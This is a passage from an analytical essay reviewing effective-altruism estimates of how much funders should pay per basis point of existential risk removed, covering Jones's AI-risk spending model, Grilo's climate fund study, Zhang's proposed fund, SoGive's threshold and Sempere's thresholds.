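In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) also leaves future generations out of his main estimate, but he reaches far larger sums. He values a life at about $10 million, as US government agencies do when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than US annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Avoiding a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000 per person.

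He then asks how much to spend when spending only partly works. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Valuing a life at $5 million lowers the best amount to 8.3% of GDP, and valuing it at $15 million raises it to 20.2%. Across 10 million runs with randomly chosen inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or too hard to reduce.

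The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but the 33 basis points of risk it removes are worth only $33,000, at $1,000 each. The model appears to include the cost of only one year of the ten. A smaller programme could still be worthwhile. Jones's minimum is 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion. Over ten years that costs about $8,500 a person, so it breaks even if it removes 8.5 basis points.

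Most of the distance between Jones and Horton comes from the price of a life, as the same sum shows with different inputs.

| People counted | Value of a life | Worth of a basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, worldwide | $5,000 | $4 billion |
| 340 million Americans | $10 million | $340 billion |
| 8 billion, worldwide | $10 million | $8 trillion |

For the same 8 billion people, the higher value makes a basis point worth 2,000 times as much. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) presented Jones's paper to the Forum in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, and a commenter objected on these grounds, arguing that if global health charities can save a life for $5,000, the same money would save far more lives there, and with near certainty.

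The reply was that Jones was addressing American policymakers, whose cost-benefit analyses value a life at $10 million and count American lives. A government deciding how much its citizens should give up for their own safety can reasonably use that figure, because the citizens would otherwise spend most of the money on their own consumption. A donor who could buy malaria nets instead should use $5,000 per life.

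## How the figures were later used to judge projects

In 2022 Vasco Grilo, who posts his cost-effectiveness models on the Forum, used answers to Zhang's question to judge the Climate Change Fund run by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, he estimated how much existential risk the fund removes per dollar and compared the result with the median of six funding bars. By his estimate, the fund removed less than a third as much risk per dollar as the median bar required.

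### The climate fund

Grilo put the existential risk from climate change at one basis point. This is the geometric mean of three guesses: Ord's 1 in 1,000, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 from 80,000 Hours, and John Halstead's 1 in 100,000. On current policies humanity will emit about 3.76 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2020 and 2100, so preventing a trillion tonnes would remove about 0.273 of a basis point. Johannes Ackva, who leads the climate team at Founders Pledge, guessed that the fund prevents a tonne for somewhere between a hundredth of a cent and $10. On average over that range, a billion dollars prevents 2.34 trillion tonnes, so the fund achieves

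2.34 × 0.273 ≈ 0.64 basis points per billion dollars,

or one basis point for about $1.6 billion.

The cheap end of Ackva's range produces nearly all of that average. In the median run of Grilo's simulation, a basis point costs about $160 billion, and the fund misses the bar in more than 95% of runs. Grilo suspected that even the average was too generous, since it implies that a dollar given to the fund prevents 7,000 times as many tonnes as a dollar spent on reforestation. The size of the risk matters just as much. If the simulation had used only Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, the average would have been ten times higher and the fund would have cleared the bar easily.

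The bar was 2.17 basis points per billion dollars, or about $460 million per basis point. It was based on six figures. Four were answers from the thread, by Zhang, Habryka, Skade and Kiely, and a fifth was Cotra's $20 billion. The sixth came from a private message whose sender valued averting a catastrophe at $1 trillion to $100 trillion, which Grilo converted to $1 billion per basis point. He left out Horton and Sempere because their calculations seemed to understate how much risk reduction a dollar should buy. He was right to do so, since both had worked out what a basis point is worth. He also left out Stein-Perlman's answer, but gave no reason.

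Founders Pledge did not dispute the conclusion. Ackva said he already nudged people away from climate when they asked where extra money should go. Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's research director, added that many of its 1,700 members are unwilling to choose freely among causes, and that their money would not otherwise reach effective charities. This limits what the test can show, because a funding bar describes what else the same money could buy, and for a donor who will only give to climate work, the alternative is another climate charity.

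### The current margin and the last dollar

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after disasters such as nuclear war, objected that Grilo had combined answers to two different questions. Zhang had asked about the current margin, while Cotra had described Open Philanthropy's last dollar. Denkenberger thought the last dollar was the better standard. Using it would lower the bar from 2.17 to 0.05 basis points per billion dollars, and the climate fund would clear it by a factor of about 13.

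Grilo replied that money moves fairly freely between longtermist funders, so their last dollars should all do about the same amount of good. He thought Open Philanthropy's figure was lower than the others mainly because it was an underestimate.

Denkenberger then argued that if a funder will eventually pay for every project more cost-effective than the last dollar it spends, it should pay now for any such project that will disappear within a few years, even if other projects look better today. Preparing for a nuclear war is urgent because the war could come at any time. He found climate change harder to classify, since most of the damage is a century away but each chance to prevent emissions is lost once they occur.

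His principle is sound, but applying it requires a good estimate of the last dollar's cost-effectiveness. A funder that turns down projects at $1 billion per basis point today but expects to pay $20 billion per basis point later is planning badly, unless it lacks the staff to find and check the cheaper projects. A large gap between the current and future funding thresholds is therefore a reason to doubt one of them. Cotra deliberately made hers conservative, so Grilo was probably right about the number.

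Grilo also pointed to specific alternatives, using Denkenberger's own papers. Their estimates for developing foods that could survive a catastrophe run from 20 to 80,000 basis points per billion dollars, across two models and averaged over roughly the first $100 million. Even the low end, $50 million per basis point, is more cost-effective than the climate fund. The high end is hard to believe, because it would mean that $100 million could raise the value of the long-term future by 80%. For AI safety research, once the field has received $3 billion, the 2022 estimates run from 0.2 to 100 basis points per billion dollars, or from $5 billion down to $10 million per basis point.

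### Zhang's own use of the range, and his warning

Zhang used his figures to judge projects before Grilo did. In about March 2022, his proposal *.01% Fund* described a fund that would give $30,000 to $10 million to new projects, and larger funders could take over the ones that did well. A project would qualify if, assuming everything went well, it could remove at least one basis point of existential risk at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion, counting people's time as well as money. That assumption makes the test much easier to pass. A project that costs $100 million and has a one in ten chance of removing a basis point costs $1 billion per basis point on average, if funders have to spend the whole sum either way.

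A commenter asked Zhang how much risk existing longtermist projects removed, and he had no model on hand for any of them. He said that most work so far had gone into building the movement and setting priorities, and that in AI, people understood too little to say confidently whether they were raising or lowering the risk.

That August, Eli Lifland used Zhang's range in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* to calculate the cost of saving a life. Counting only present lives, he got $125 to $1,250, compared with GiveWell's figure of $4,500 at the time. But Zhang had proposed what funders should be willing to pay, and Lifland treated this as what they would have to pay. One commenter noted that, similarly, proposing that GiveWell support charities that save a life for $500 does not show that any such charities exist. Another was content to rely on the figure, saying that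 Zhang had thought about it for only a few hours but knew the large projects well, and that others had thought about it for longer.

On 21 September 2022 Zhang added a note to his original answer and to the fund proposal, calling the figures off the cuff and "very not robust". He still thought it reasonable for people short of time to use them roughly, partly because others had reached similar numbers independently. He worried that a growing secondary literature or large decisions resting on his numbers could produce "information cascades", in which people adopt an earlier judgement instead of forming their own, and later readers mistake the agreement for independent support. He now leaned towards thinking a 0.01% cut in risk costs more than he had said. But he also thought that overspending on marginal projects does more harm than underspending, which was a reason to keep the bar strict.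 He also said he had no real plans to launch the fund.

Grilo's climate study was out by the next day, 22 September, and probably came before the note. That day, Grilo (2022) used the median again in *How much donations are needed to neutralise the annual x-risk footprint*. He spread Ord's risk over a century and divided it by the world's population, which gave each person a yearly share of 0.231 in a trillion. He then treated 2.17 basis points per billion dollars as the Long-Term Future Fund's actual results, although nobody in the thread had measured them, and concluded that a donation of $1.07 would cancel one person's share.

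Grilo also noted that his median was 70% of the midpoint of the range in Zhang's fund proposal. Zhang's $300 million was one of the two middle values that set the median, so the similarity is not independent support for Zhang's range. According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa also used Zhang's estimate, working backwards from it in a private document to put prices on everything in effective altruism.

Denkenberger used the thread more cautiously in December 2022. A survey of institutions worth influencing, such as the US president's executive office, seemed to include an estimate that $1 billion spent over ten years could cut existential risk by one percentage point, or $10 million per basis point. He wondered whether he had misread the period, because spending $100 billion over a century would give about $1 billion per basis point, in line with the thread. The reply confirmed the lower figure but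 advised taking it with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt", because the model was mainly meant to rank institutions against each other. Denkenberger called the figure quite optimistic, though comparing it with the thread could show only that it was unusual, not that it was wrong.

### SoGive's standard

SoGive wanted a threshold it could use to choose which longtermist charities to recommend. In July 2023 its lead researcher, Spencer Ericson, sorted overlapping answers into three columns, for highly cost-effective work, middling work and an upper limit. The medians were $100 million, $1 billion and $5.17 billion. He converted the $1 billion median to pounds and tentatively proposed £750 million per basis point as a "Longtermist Gold Standard". He quoted Zhang's warning in full above the figures and said it probably applied to the other answers too.

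Ericson included Stein-Perlman, whom Grilo had omitted, and Sempere's estimates in the trillions, which Grilo had excluded. With so few answers, such choices matter a great deal. The table gives one figure per person: $50 million from Stein-Perlman, $100 million from Kiely, $154 million from Skade, $300 million from Zhang, $1 billion each from Habryka and the anonymous correspondent, $3.5 billion from Horton, $20 billion from Cotra and $70 billion from Sempere.

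| Answers included | Median price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Grilo's six | $460 million |
| Grilo's six without Cotra | $300 million |
| Grilo's six with Stein-Perlman in place of Cotra | about $200 million |
| All nine | $1 billion |

A project that costs $400 million per basis point passes on the first and last rows and fails on the other two. Grilo's bar also depends on the unit used for averaging. It is the median of six answers, which is the average of the middle two, Zhang's and Habryka's. Averaging those in dollars per basis point instead of basis points per dollar raises the bar from $460 million to $650 million.

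A reader asked Ericson why a donor needs a threshold at all, instead of funding the best projects until the money runs out. He answered that a donor needs one to know when to stop and save the remaining money for better opportunities. The reader suggested first estimating the cost-effectiveness of real projects, then funding the best share of them and using the results to set the threshold for later years. That would base the threshold on things a donor can buy rather than on a survey of opinions.

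Ericson also tried to price the difference between cutting this century's risk and cutting the total risk over all time. In SoGive's 800,000-year example, cutting total risk by one basis point requires cutting the risk in every century by 1,656 basis points. If that future contains 100 trillion beings, at £5,000 a life, the basis point of total risk is worth £50 trillion, or about £30 billion for each of the 1,656. But the £30 billion is an average, and the first basis points cut achieve very little. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect to last six centuries, and lowering the risk by one basis point in every century adds about four months to that.

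Ericson acknowledged that the standard is also hard to apply, because most longtermist projects publish no estimate of how much risk they remove and he knew of no clearly reliable way for an outsider to make one. He suggested applying the threshold to whole categories, such as projects in Europe that reduce AI risk. This avoids some false precision, but someone still has to estimate what the category achieves.

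### Sempere's thresholds

SoGive also commissioned Sempere to work out thresholds by other means. He published the results on the Forum in July 2026 and described them as very old work. The inputs are older than the post, since his estimate of how many people work on AI safety starts from a 2022 count and he cites a Rethink Priorities model from late 2023.

The lowest of Sempere's three thresholds is $5.4 million per basis point (0.01%) of existential risk, which is the available funds divided by the total risk. The second is the cost of removing a basis point through technical AI safety research, which he considered fairly easy to expand. If a proposed project costs more per basis point, the donor could fund the research instead. He estimated what the whole field had cost and how much risk it had removed. For illustration, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $1 billion.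 If they removed 0.2% of existential risk, each basis point would cost $50 million. Sempere used ranges: 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 a year, three to seven years, and a risk reduction of 0.01% to 2%. The median estimate was about $27 million per basis point.

The mean of the same model is about $94 billion, because in a few runs the field achieves almost nothing and the price becomes enormous. Averaging basis points per dollar, rather than dollars per basis point, gives about $7 million. SoGive's editors doubted all four inputs. They suspected that the field was smaller, its careers shorter and its effect larger than the model assumed, any of which would lower the price. They also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

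A more serious doubt is whether the field has lowered the risk at all. Sempere noted that people from a closely connected community had helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that drawing attention to the power of AI may have encouraged less scrupulous companies to build it. He counted only the field's positive effects, reasoning that technical research itself does little harm.

The third threshold is a ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point (0.01%) of risk removed, above which Sempere would reject any project. He imagined the largest effort humanity could plausibly organise, with 10 million to 100 million people earning $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years, and assumed that it cut the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. Near the middle of these ranges, 32 million people at $63,000 a year for 16 years would cost about $32 trillion, or about $3 billion for each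 of the 10,000 basis points. He admitted that the ceiling does not strictly bind a small donor, who may care more about the future than governments do. But he took a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency, because a method that expensive could not solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it.

Grilo's climate fund costs $1.6 billion per basis point, which is below the ceiling but nearly 60 times the cost of the AI safety research. Zhang's $100 million also looks too high by that comparison, provided more funding for the research would still reduce risk at $27 million per basis point.

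One conversion in Sempere's review of earlier figures is wrong. According to the review, the Rethink Priorities model's default is a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, which he converts to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. His figures would put the cost of these hypothetical projects below even the $5.4 million threshold, while the corrected figures make them a worse buy than AI safety research.

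The true cost per basis point may be even higher. Rethink Priorities explains that its model measures proportional cuts in yearly risk, and that it thought no single project, even a billion-dollar one, would remove much of any threat. If the 0.6% is a share of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate, it amounts to only 10 basis points, and each would cost $800 million to $2 billion.

### How the available money changes the threshold

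Sempere's lowest threshold is proportional to the money available. Using Ord's estimate of total risk, the movement's $50 billion in 2021 gives a threshold of $30 million. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and with it the Future Fund, one of the larger funders that Zhang had hoped would take over his projects. If the collapse removed a third of the $50 billion, for example, the threshold would have fallen to $20 million. Sempere wrote after the collapse, so his figure of $3 billion to $15 billion for the available funds should already exclude that money.

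When EA Funds announced a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects, it wrote of a coming "wave", apparently of new funding, and argued that small projects would still need backers when it arrived. An extra $20 billion for existential risk would raise Sempere's threshold by $12 million, more than tripling it. The extra money could also make his AI safety comparison useless. He warned that a new billionaire might fund all the plausible research, leaving nothing to buy at $27 million.

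### Whether a basis point saves the far future

In June 2024, Grilo returned to his median in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* to question the value of reducing extinction risk. He began with a standard calculation. If a dollar removes 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ of extinction risk and the future holds 1.4 × 10⁵² lives in expectation, then a dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives. He had collected the median for existential risk and assumed that people would have given similar answers for extinction. He thinks extinction would very probably not be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species might evolve or AI might succeed us.

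Grilo objected to the multiplication because it assumes that when extinction becomes less likely, futures with astronomical numbers of people become more likely in proportion. He expected most of the probability to move to futures only slightly better than extinction. In his most extreme example, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He illustrated this with a formula in which the effect on a future worth v lives shrinks as e⁻ᵛ, so the gain from astronomically large futures is practically zero.

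That formula is implausible because it implies that preventing extinction would not save even the people alive today. The effect has already vanished at a few hundred lives. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that preventing a death adds a great deal to life expectancy, however short the period of danger, unless the person was about to die anyway. Another commenter, finm, imagined a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island who must survive a dangerous week at sea to get home, and who would then probably live for decades. They disagreed about whether humanity is in a similar position, and finm accepted that the usual picture can make the similarity look more obvious than it is.

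Grilo's argument affects how much a 0.01% cut in existential risk is worth, so it matters most to a donor choosing between existential risk and global health. It gives no reason for a funder choosing among ways to prevent extinction to change the price it will pay, unless some of those ways leave humanity with better prospects than others.
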